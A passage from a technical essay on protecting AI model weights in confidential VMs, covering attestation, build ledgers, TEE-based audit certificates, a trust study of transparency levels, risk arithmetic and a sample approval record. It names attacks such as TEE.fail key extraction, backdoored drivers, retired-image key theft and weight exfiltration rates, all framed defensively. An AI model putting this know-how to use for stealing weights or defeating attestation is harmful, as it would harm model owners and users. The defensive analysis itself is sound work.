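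Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues built a prototype in about 3,500 lines of C++. It runs in SGX enclaves and can register 1,550 claims a second. They used it to record the builds of several open-source projects, including the Triton inference server. This record lets an owner trace a Triton binary to its source and find out who released it. The receipts would have been just as valid for the versions of Triton in which Wiz later found a way to take over the server.

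The ledger therefore provides evidence that the binary was built from the stated source, as long as the build is reproducible or took place in a TEE. The owner still depends on whoever signed the claims about the code's quality, and on auditors to notice if a signer was careless or dishonest. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues write that their approach "does not quite solve the problem" but makes it tractable.

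### How Attestable Audit joins an audit to a binary

A ledger can store a statement that some code passed an audit, but the owner has to trust the signer. Imamura proposes running the audit inside a TEE, so that the hardware's signature shows which audit program ran and what result it produced. The developer doesn't have to reveal the source code or the binary.

The scheme needs two programs, a builder and an auditor, each in its own TEE. Imamura takes the builder from earlier work by Hugenroth and colleagues. It compiles the source and issues a certificate, which is an attestation report that covers these values:

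```
build certificate = (hash of source, hash of build settings,
                     measurement of the resulting binary)
```

The auditor receives the same source and runs the chosen tests, such as fuzzing, static analysis, an AI review or a proof checker. Its certificate covers a longer list:

```
audit certificate = (hash of source, hash of build settings,
                     hash of any private extra input,
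                     audit settings, verdicts)
```

The audit settings and verdicts are public, but the verifier sees only hashes of everything else. The verifier links the certificates to a running VM in four steps.

1. It obtains the VM's measurement through ordinary attestation.
2. It works out the builder's expected measurement from the builder's public release, and checks that a genuine TEE running that builder issued the build certificate.
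3. It checks the auditor and the audit certificate in the same way.
4. It confirms that both certificates contain the same source hash and the same hash of the build settings, and that the binary's measurement in the build certificate equals the VM's measurement.

If every step succeeds, the binary in the VM came from source code that received those verdicts. Suppose a developer has a clean driver and a version with a backdoor. The developer audits the clean driver but gives the cloud provider the backdoored one. The build certificate for the backdoored binary contains the hash of the backdoored source, which differs from the hash in the audit certificate, so the fourth step fails. The developer can't forge a certificate without breaking the TEE, and altering the auditor would change the auditor's own measurement.

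This is the most direct answer to the problem of closed software, because the maker of a closed driver or GPU firmware could keep the code secret and still give the model owner more than a bare digest. The build doesn't have to be reproducible either, since the builder's certificate replaces the comparison between independent builds. That could matter in the long run. *Transparency has value* argues that projects tend to lose reproducibility as their tools and dependencies change.

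### What the prototype did, and the scheme's limits

Imamura has implemented only a small part of the scheme. The prototype takes a Python script, checks its syntax, and runs Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for common insecure patterns. It runs in an SGX enclave on a rented Microsoft server, and the signed report includes the verdicts and the script's hash. The prototype has no builder, because the script needs no compiling, and it covers only the creation of certificates. It shows that an existing audit tool can run in an enclave and produce a signed result. Auditing a GPU driver of a million lines, with its build system and dependencies, would be far more work.

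The builder and the auditor both become part of the model owner's TCB. The builder's compiler and the auditor's tools must be correct and free of malicious code, so Imamura requires developers to open both programs to public inspection. The owner can then rely on one examination of them for every product that uses them. But an auditor that handles fuzzing, AI review and proof checking would be a large piece of software.

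A verdict is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it, and Imamura deliberately leaves the relying party to judge the tool. For example, Bandit might find nothing wrong with a script that sends the weights to another company over an ordinary encrypted connection, because nothing about that code is technically insecure, and the certificate would correctly prove that Bandit found nothing.

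Developers can also choose which certificates to show. Suppose an AI auditor detects a certain backdoor in 90% of its runs. A developer who runs it 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one clean verdict, and can publish only that one. Imamura therefore advises relying parties to specify which audits they require. An owner could also require the auditor to record each run in a public ledger before starting it, so that anyone could see which runs had no published result.

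The certificates depend on machines that the owner never deals with directly. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation signing keys using equipment costing less than $1,000. A dishonest developer who hosts the auditor has physical access and a reason to use it. Imamura recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company with no stake in the result. If someone finds a flaw in the TEE's firmware, the chip's maker revokes the affected version, and the developer has to repeat the build and the audit on a corrected machine.

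An audit of one program doesn't cover the libraries it loads at run time. If the owner's inference server loads a video decoder from the VM's disk, the server's certificates can all be valid even if the decoder has a serious flaw. The VM's own attestation has to cover the decoder separately, and somebody has to audit the decoder too.

### Three levels of transparency

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* arranges several of these techniques into steps that a company can adopt one at a time. It sets three conditions for any component. Reviewers must be able to learn something about its security by inspecting it (reviewability) and publish a signed statement about it (certifiability), and users must be able to confirm that the reviewed version is the one running (attestability). The framework leaves out hardware because nobody has a practical way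 to verify that each finished chip matches its published design.

| Level | Who reviews the code | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The maker's own staff | A signed endorsement of each binary, in a public log |
| 2 | Also outside reviewers whom the maker admits | Reproducible builds and published results |
| 3 | Also anyone who wants to | Open source code |

At level 1, outsiders can't read the code, but the maker can't disown a release, and a customer can check that everyone else received the same binary. A maker of closed GPU firmware could reach this level without revealing any secrets. At level 2, reviewers rebuild the binary themselves, which connects their verdicts to the measurement. The paper warns that users have to read these verdicts, because a certificate can also report serious problems.

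The framework can also be used for urgent updates that an owner may have to approve within hours. The maker can release a patch at once with a signed promise that an outside reviewer will certify it by a certain date. The owner can then approve the patch provisionally and withdraw approval if it hasn't been certified by that date. Reviewers who later find a flaw can publish a signed alert in the same log, and the owner's verifier can check for these automatically.

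### What non-experts made of the levels

The framework's designers also tested how these levels affect people's trust. Between August and November 2024 they recruited 817 people without special expertise and analyzed 758 responses. Each participant watched a video about confidential computing and then saw six imaginary virtual assistants. Each assistant needed a different type of personal data and had either one of the three levels of transparency or none. Participants rated how comfortable they would be using each one.

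About half the participants saw a short, general explanation. They were least comfortable with an assistant that nobody had reviewed and most comfortable with level 2. The other half watched a more detailed video, about a minute longer, and had to answer ten questions about it instead of three. Their comfort rose steadily from level 1 to level 3, and three quarters of them preferred level 3 to level 2.

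The short explanation left some people with serious misunderstandings. Although the video said otherwise, 18% believed that reviewers could see or alter users' personal data. For them, letting anyone review the code would have meant letting anyone read their messages. Another 11% thought that outside reviewers hired by the company were the only real experts or had better access to the system, even though the researchers had labeled all reviewers as experts. With the detailed explanation, the first figure fell to 6% and the second to zero. The researchers had also reworded the description of level 2, which may account for part of the second change.

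The study measured participants' comfort, not the assistants' safety. The imaginary assistants differed in who had reviewed them, but participants weren't told what the reviewers had found. People were still more willing to share their data when they knew a review had taken place. A company could therefore gain its customers' trust by announcing an audit, whatever the auditors reported. Some participants were more careful, and wrote in their answers that reviewers make mistakes too.

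## What a decision to accept a measurement assumes

The model owner now has a true match and, for some components, a review, a signed claim or a proof. But the owner has not read most of the code, so releasing the key means accepting other people's judgments about it. The owner can assess those judgments only after finding out what they were.

### Five questions for each layer

For each layer of the software, the owner can ask who chose the reference value, what they examined, which attacker they had in mind, how recently they looked, and who will withdraw the value if the code turns out to be flawed. The answers below are invented but plausible for an owner who relies mostly on software makers.

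| Layer | Who chose the value? | What did they examine? | Against which attacker? | When? | Who withdraws it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | The cloud provider | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The provider, perhaps without notice |
| Linux kernel and its settings | The distribution | Individual patches, and whether the kernel runs on common hardware | Mostly hostile programs and network strangers | Last month | The owner, after reading security notices |
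| GPU driver and CUDA libraries | NVIDIA | Unknown outside NVIDIA | Unknown outside NVIDIA | At release | The owner, after reading NVIDIA's bulletins |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA | Unknown outside NVIDIA | Unknown outside NVIDIA | At release | NVIDIA |
| Inference server and libraries | The owner's engineers | Their own changes, but few of the libraries | Clients who send malformed requests | Last week | Nobody in particular |

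The owner wants protection from the cloud provider, but the provider chose the reference value for the firmware. An owner who copies that value from the provider's website can confirm only that the provider loaded the firmware it announced. The kernel's reviewers may have been careful, but they mostly considered attackers other than the provider.

Having no one responsible for withdrawing acceptance of a measurement is also risky. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, warns of "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks, in which an attacker starts a retired image that can still get the key.

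Some assumptions don't belong to any one layer. For example, the owner assumes that the measurement identifies the program that will receive the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a case where it doesn't. The company runs many containers inside one confidential VM. They start after the launch measurement, so they all have the same attestation. If the company had released secrets based on the launch measurement alone, any container could have fetched a secret meant for another. The company therefore had to create a separate identity for each workload.

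The owner also has to trust everyone who can change the rules for releasing the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a person who can edit the key server's policy can in effect decrypt the model. If the owner uses the cloud provider's own key service, the provider may be able to bypass the policy.

### Who holds the assumptions under RFC 9334

The owner's key server may have no record of any of these answers. Under the RFC, the reference value provider and the verifier's owner make the choices behind them, and the key server, as the relying party, receives only the verifier's signed result.

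Birkholz and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the relying party needs a trust relationship with one entity instead of many. It is also convenient, because the result can be as simple as a yes or no, and the key server can apply the same rule to AMD and Intel machines without interpreting either kind of evidence. But the key server's staff can't learn from a yes that nobody has read the GPU firmware, or that the last kernel review ignored hostile hosts. The RFC defines no message for explaining why somebody chose a reference value.

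A cautious relying party can ask the verifier to attest to its own software first. This helps against a compromised verifier, but an uncompromised one can still apply a bad policy. Birkholz and colleagues note that the whole process fails if an attacker can change the policy or the reference values. They recommend taking care to keep both confidential, since they could help an attacker understand the defenses. The relying party may therefore have trouble seeing the assumptions behind a decision, even if it asks.

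Relying parties can also overestimate what a verifier has checked. *Move fast, make shit*, by the Google engineer deeglaze, compares several commercial verification services. At the time, Intel's service confirmed that a TDX report was genuine and came from a host with a particular security status, but didn't check the guest's measurements. Microsoft's service also checked that the report was genuine, then copied out the measurements for the relying party to compare. Google's service did check the boot components of its own Confidential Space product. A key server that treated any signed result as approval of the code could have released the key to a VM whose measurements nobody had checked.

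An owner who runs both the verifier and the key server can see every policy and value. But the list may show only a hash and a date for a driver added two years ago, and the engineer who added it may have left.

### How much a match reduces the risk

A simple probability model helps show what the owner gains from the check. Let *s* be the chance that somebody has replaced the approved code, and *v* the chance that the approved code has a flaw the attacker can use. Assume the two are independent and that replacement code is always bad.

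```
chance of bad code before the check = 1 - (1 - s)(1 - v)
chance of bad code after a match    = v
```

Before the measurement is checked, trusting the code means assuming that nobody has swapped it and that the approved version has no flaw an attacker could exploit. A match rules out a swap but doesn't change the probability that the approved version has such a flaw.

| s | v | Before the check | After a match | Share of the risk removed |
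|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.01 | 91% |

For the same chance of a swap, the check removes most of the risk when the approved code is good, but less than a fifth when it isn't. It reduces the risk by *s*(1 − *v*), where *s* is the chance of a swap and *v* is the chance that the approved code is flawed, because preventing a swap helps only if the approved code is sound. After a match, the owner can reduce the remaining risk only by lowering *v*, through reviewing the code, removing parts of it, or updating it.

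To decide where to start, the owner can estimate *v* for each layer. Suppose the chance of a usable flaw is 1% for the virtual firmware, 5% for the kernel, 10% for the driver and CUDA libraries, 3% for the GPU firmware and 15% for the inference server. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is

```
v = 1 - (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.85) = 0.30
```

Reducing the inference server's figure from 15% to 5% brings the total down to 22%, while making the virtual firmware perfect brings it down only to 29.5%. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but rough estimates are enough to show that a month of work on the firmware would probably be wasted.

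The owner can also drop the assumption that the check never fails. Let *e* be the chance that swapped code passes, for example because the attacker can forge reports.

```
chance of bad code after a match = 1 - (1 - s)(1 - v) / (1 - s + s × e)
```

With *s* at 0.10 and *e* at 0.05, the risk after a match rises from 30% to 30.4% for the worse code, which hardly matters, but from 1% to about 1.5% for the better code, an increase of half. Stronger attestation therefore helps owners most when their software is already good. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that, for Apple's AI service on Google's servers, attestation of components that could leak users' data is based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. If an attacker had a 5% chance of defeating each one independently, the chance of defeating both would be 0.25%, and the risk for the better code would fall back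 to almost exactly 1%.

### Why v depends on the attacker

The value of *v* depends on the attacker as well as the code, because a flaw that one attacker can use may be useless to another. For the same VM, an owner might put *v* at 3% for a stranger who can only send requests, and at 30% for a host that also controls the VM's devices, memory sharing and timing. If the attacker made the driver and added a backdoor, *v* is 100%.

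The value of *v* also depends on the attacker's tools. An attacker who gained access to a model like GPT-6 Cyber would have a higher *v* for the same kernel.

The owner's defenses can change what the attacker does. A host that can swap the code has no reason to spend money looking for flaws in it. Once attestation blocks the swap, finding a flaw becomes the host's best option, so it is more likely to find one. Assuming that *s* and *v* are independent therefore makes the check look a little better than it is.

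Approving several versions also raises *v*, because a hostile host can choose which one to run. If four versions each have a 10% chance of a usable flaw, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 10% if they all share the same flaws, 34% if their flaws are independent, and somewhere in between if their flaws tend to occur together. It can be higher than 34% if a flaw in one version makes flaws in the others less likely.

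Owners of very valuable models face the most capable attackers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarize a report by the research organization RAND, which defines five security levels for model weights. The top two cover attackers up to the most capable states. For these levels, RAND requires that the code in the TEE be specified, audited and signed in advance, and that the audit cover leaks of the weights. At the highest level, it also recommends employing experts to search for unknown flaws. These measures are meant to reduce *v* for an attacker who will work hard to find any remaining flaws.

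### Four common rules for accepting code

Most owners don't estimate *v*. They use a simple rule, which saves time but makes an assumption of its own.

| Rule | What it assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor signed it | The vendor is honest and competent, and controls its signing key | The vendor signs flawed code, or an attacker uses its release system |
| We built it | The source is good, and the build tools are clean | The owner faithfully compiles a flaw or a backdoor |
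| Someone audited it | The audit covered this version, this property and this attacker | The auditors examined something else, or missed the flaw |
| It is the latest version | The newest release is genuine and safer than the last | A fix isn't out yet, or the update is malicious |

According to deeglaze, almost everyone will use the vendor rule in practice. Nobody reads all the code in a modern system, so people trust its producers instead. The rule gives less protection when the producer is also the party the user wants protection from. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) points out that attestation in Apple's original Private Cloud Compute gives users limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

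Building the code yourself means you don't have to trust the vendor's build system, but other people can't rely on your build in the same way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the model owner builds the image, users can't be sure the owner didn't add a way to read their prompts. If the cloud provider builds it, the owner has the same worry about the model weights. Few customers want to do this work, either. According to deeglaze, an engineer, Microsoft once let customers try supplying their own virtual firmware, but not enough of them wanted to maintain it. deeglaze estimates that a cloud provider would need at least $20 million to support customer-supplied firmware properly, and at least $1 million a year after that.

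The audit rule depends heavily on what the audit covered. Apple (2025) published a report on its controls over Private Cloud Compute's *provisioning* system for the year to July 2025. The report is useful evidence about those controls, but someone who heard only that Apple had an audit might think it covered the inference software. NCC Group's review of Google's Private AI Compute reports limited coverage of several components, including attestation and the front-end server, although NCC Group considers the overall coverage reasonable. For WhatsApp's system, NCC Group (2025) lists what it reviewed in detail, including the modified boot loader, the GPU configuration and the logs. A customer can compare a list like that with the property they need.

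Using the latest version is usually a sensible way to fix known flaws, but LiteLLM's malicious October release was the latest version until it was removed. Tinfoil, a company that runs AI models in confidential VMs, describes a partial defense in its *Security and Privacy FAQ*. Where its tools support this, it waits before adopting new versions of other people's software, which gives the maintainers time to withdraw a malicious release. The delay also postpones security fixes, so the owner needs an exception for urgent ones.

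The audit rule and the latest-version rule often conflict, because the maker has usually released a newer version by the time an audit ends. An owner who then has someone review only the changes relies on both the original audit and that review.

### What confidential AI services tell their users

Companies that sell confidential AI are often accurate about what attestation proves about the code's identity, but overstate what it proves about how the code will behave.

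Tinfoil is mostly careful in its FAQ. It says that its software checks on each connection that the VM runs "the exact open-source code and model weights we publish", and that attestation is no warranty against hidden hardware flaws and "does not replace your own security review". But its list of threats it doesn't protect against covers hardware flaws, side channels and denial of service, and omits flaws in its own inference software. Tinfoil's *Publish, Audit, Attest* (2025) goes further and claims that its public code, automated builds, public log and attestation together "ensure that the code running inside the Tinfoil enclave is trustworthy". These measures can't ensure that, because somebody still has to inspect the code and judge it correctly. Tinfoil also writes that all the enclave code fits in a handful of files, but that can't include the operating system and the inference server,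 which its own verification covers.

The AI company Cohere's *Security Model* for its Model Vault Encrypted service has the same gap. Cohere lists itself among the parties that users don't have to trust, and writes that its staff cannot read prompts or responses. But it lists the container images among the things users do have to trust, and its list of remaining risks omits flaws in the inference code. A user who hasn't audited that code is trusting Cohere's engineering to have kept such flaws out. Cohere is admirably exact about closed firmware components, writing that attestation proves them "genuine and at a known version" but that outsiders can't audit them as they can Cohere's open code.

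Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, from 2024, also contains both kinds of statement. Apple promises that users' devices will send data only to machines that prove they run "publicly listed software", which accurately describes what a match shows. It also promises that nobody but the user, "not even" Apple, can access the data. The second promise depends on software that Apple writes and approves. Apple allowed itself up to 90 days to publish a listed version for inspection, so a phone could trust a release that no outsider had yet been able to examine. In the 2026 announcement about Google's servers, Apple is more modest about timing and says the full set of protections will arrive gradually over the summer.

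Meta promises that any attempt to weaken the confidentiality of its WhatsApp system will make the system "fail closed or become publicly discoverable". The system didn't meet this requirement when Trail of Bits first examined it. According to heise online, both audits of the system concluded that its security still depends on assumptions of trust.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* contains the most complete list of limits. It describes almost exactly the model owner's situation, with encrypted weights and a key that depends on attestation. The threats that NVIDIA says its design does not protect against include vulnerable inference code, a malicious image supplied by the model provider, an application that logs what users send, and a compromised administrator of the key-release system. The list does not include flaws in NVIDIA's own driver or firmware, although the document makes the supplier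 of the confidential-computing software responsible for a correct implementation and for patches.

### A record of the model owner's decision

The owner can avoid similar gaps by recording more than a hash and the word "approved". The example below, with invented details, shows what a better record might contain.

| Entry | What the owner writes |
|---|---|
| Version | Disk image 41, identified by its full measurement. The key server will refuse image 40 from 8 December 2026. |
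| Attackers considered | A cloud provider that controls the host's software, and strangers who can send requests |
| Attackers left out | AMD, NVIDIA, and anyone with physical access to the server |
| Property: the inference server sends the weights only to the GPU | Two engineers spent four days reading this version's file and network code. They found no other path. |
| Property: the host can't run its own code in the VM | The kernel includes a sandbox for AML, and the BadAML attack failed in a test. The image contains five device drivers. |
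| Property: a malformed request can't take over the server | 300 hours of fuzzing and one search by an AI model left no open findings. The image contains no video decoder. |
| Known gaps | Nobody outside NVIDIA has read the GPU firmware or the CUDA libraries. Nobody has fuzzed the GPU driver against a hostile host. |
| Expiry | 31 December 2026. The head of infrastructure withdraws the image sooner if a relevant flaw becomes public. |
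| Limits on harm | The key server is offline except during planned starts and logs every release. The VM erases the key after decrypting the weights. |

The evidence differs for each property, and none of it is proof. A manager who reads the evidence can see that the owner accepts the GPU firmware only because NVIDIA signed it. That may be fine for weights worth $1 million, but for weights worth $200 million, the manager might ask NVIDIA for an outside review or keep the model on the company's own machines.

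The limits on harm matter because some of the evidence will probably turn out to be wrong. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline by default for particularly risky models, and monitoring its use. An attacker who starts a flawed image while the server is offline can't get the key, and the log helps the owner find unplanned key releases.

Another option is to limit how fast data can leave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that a cable's bandwidth limits how much data anyone can steal through it, even after other security has failed. An attacker could copy 600 gigabytes of weights in eight minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but would need about a week at one megabyte a second, which is still plenty for text. Somebody might notice the copying during that week.

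This works better against strangers than against the host, which controls the VM's network connection and can ignore a limit set in its own software. The host already has the encrypted weights on its disks and needs only the key, which may be 32 bytes. The VM in the record therefore erases the key after use, but an attacker can still succeed by taking over the VM before then or by reading the decrypted weights directly.

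Some measures that protect users don't protect the weights. Apple has each device encrypt its request for only a few machines, so one compromised machine can read only a small share of requests. But every VM that serves the owner's model needs the weights, so an attacker who compromises a single VM with a full copy gets the whole model.

### Whether such records cost too much

Writing all this down takes time, and software changes quickly. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues note that weekly updates are common for cloud services, and that providers sometimes have to rush out security patches. If a full record takes 12 hours, weekly records take 624 hours a year, more than a third of one person's working time. An engineer who has to fill in the same form every week will probably start copying last week's answers. A copied record might be worse than none, because it would look like evidence of a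 review that never took place. A list of known gaps would also help an attacker who got hold of it.

These are good reasons to keep the records short and private, but an owner who skips them still makes the assumptions. Someone who approves a new driver in ten minutes assumes that it is safe against a hostile host, that NVIDIA's signing key is secure, and that somebody will withdraw the driver when necessary. Without a record, the next engineer can't tell whether anyone considered these assumptions, and nobody knows which approvals to reconsider when an assumption fails.

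Most weekly updates also change only a few entries. If the first record takes 12 hours and each of the 51 weekly amendments takes one, the total for the year is 63 hours, about a tenth of the original figure. The build system can fill in the version and the measurement, and the key server can enforce the expiry date. The owner can also reuse audits that others have paid for. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues expect most users to benefit from audits in this way.

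When there is no time for a review, the record can be a single line, such as "Signed by NVIDIA, fixes a serious flaw, not reviewed here, expires on Friday." It takes less than a minute to write, and the key server will stop accepting the driver on Friday unless somebody has reviewed it.
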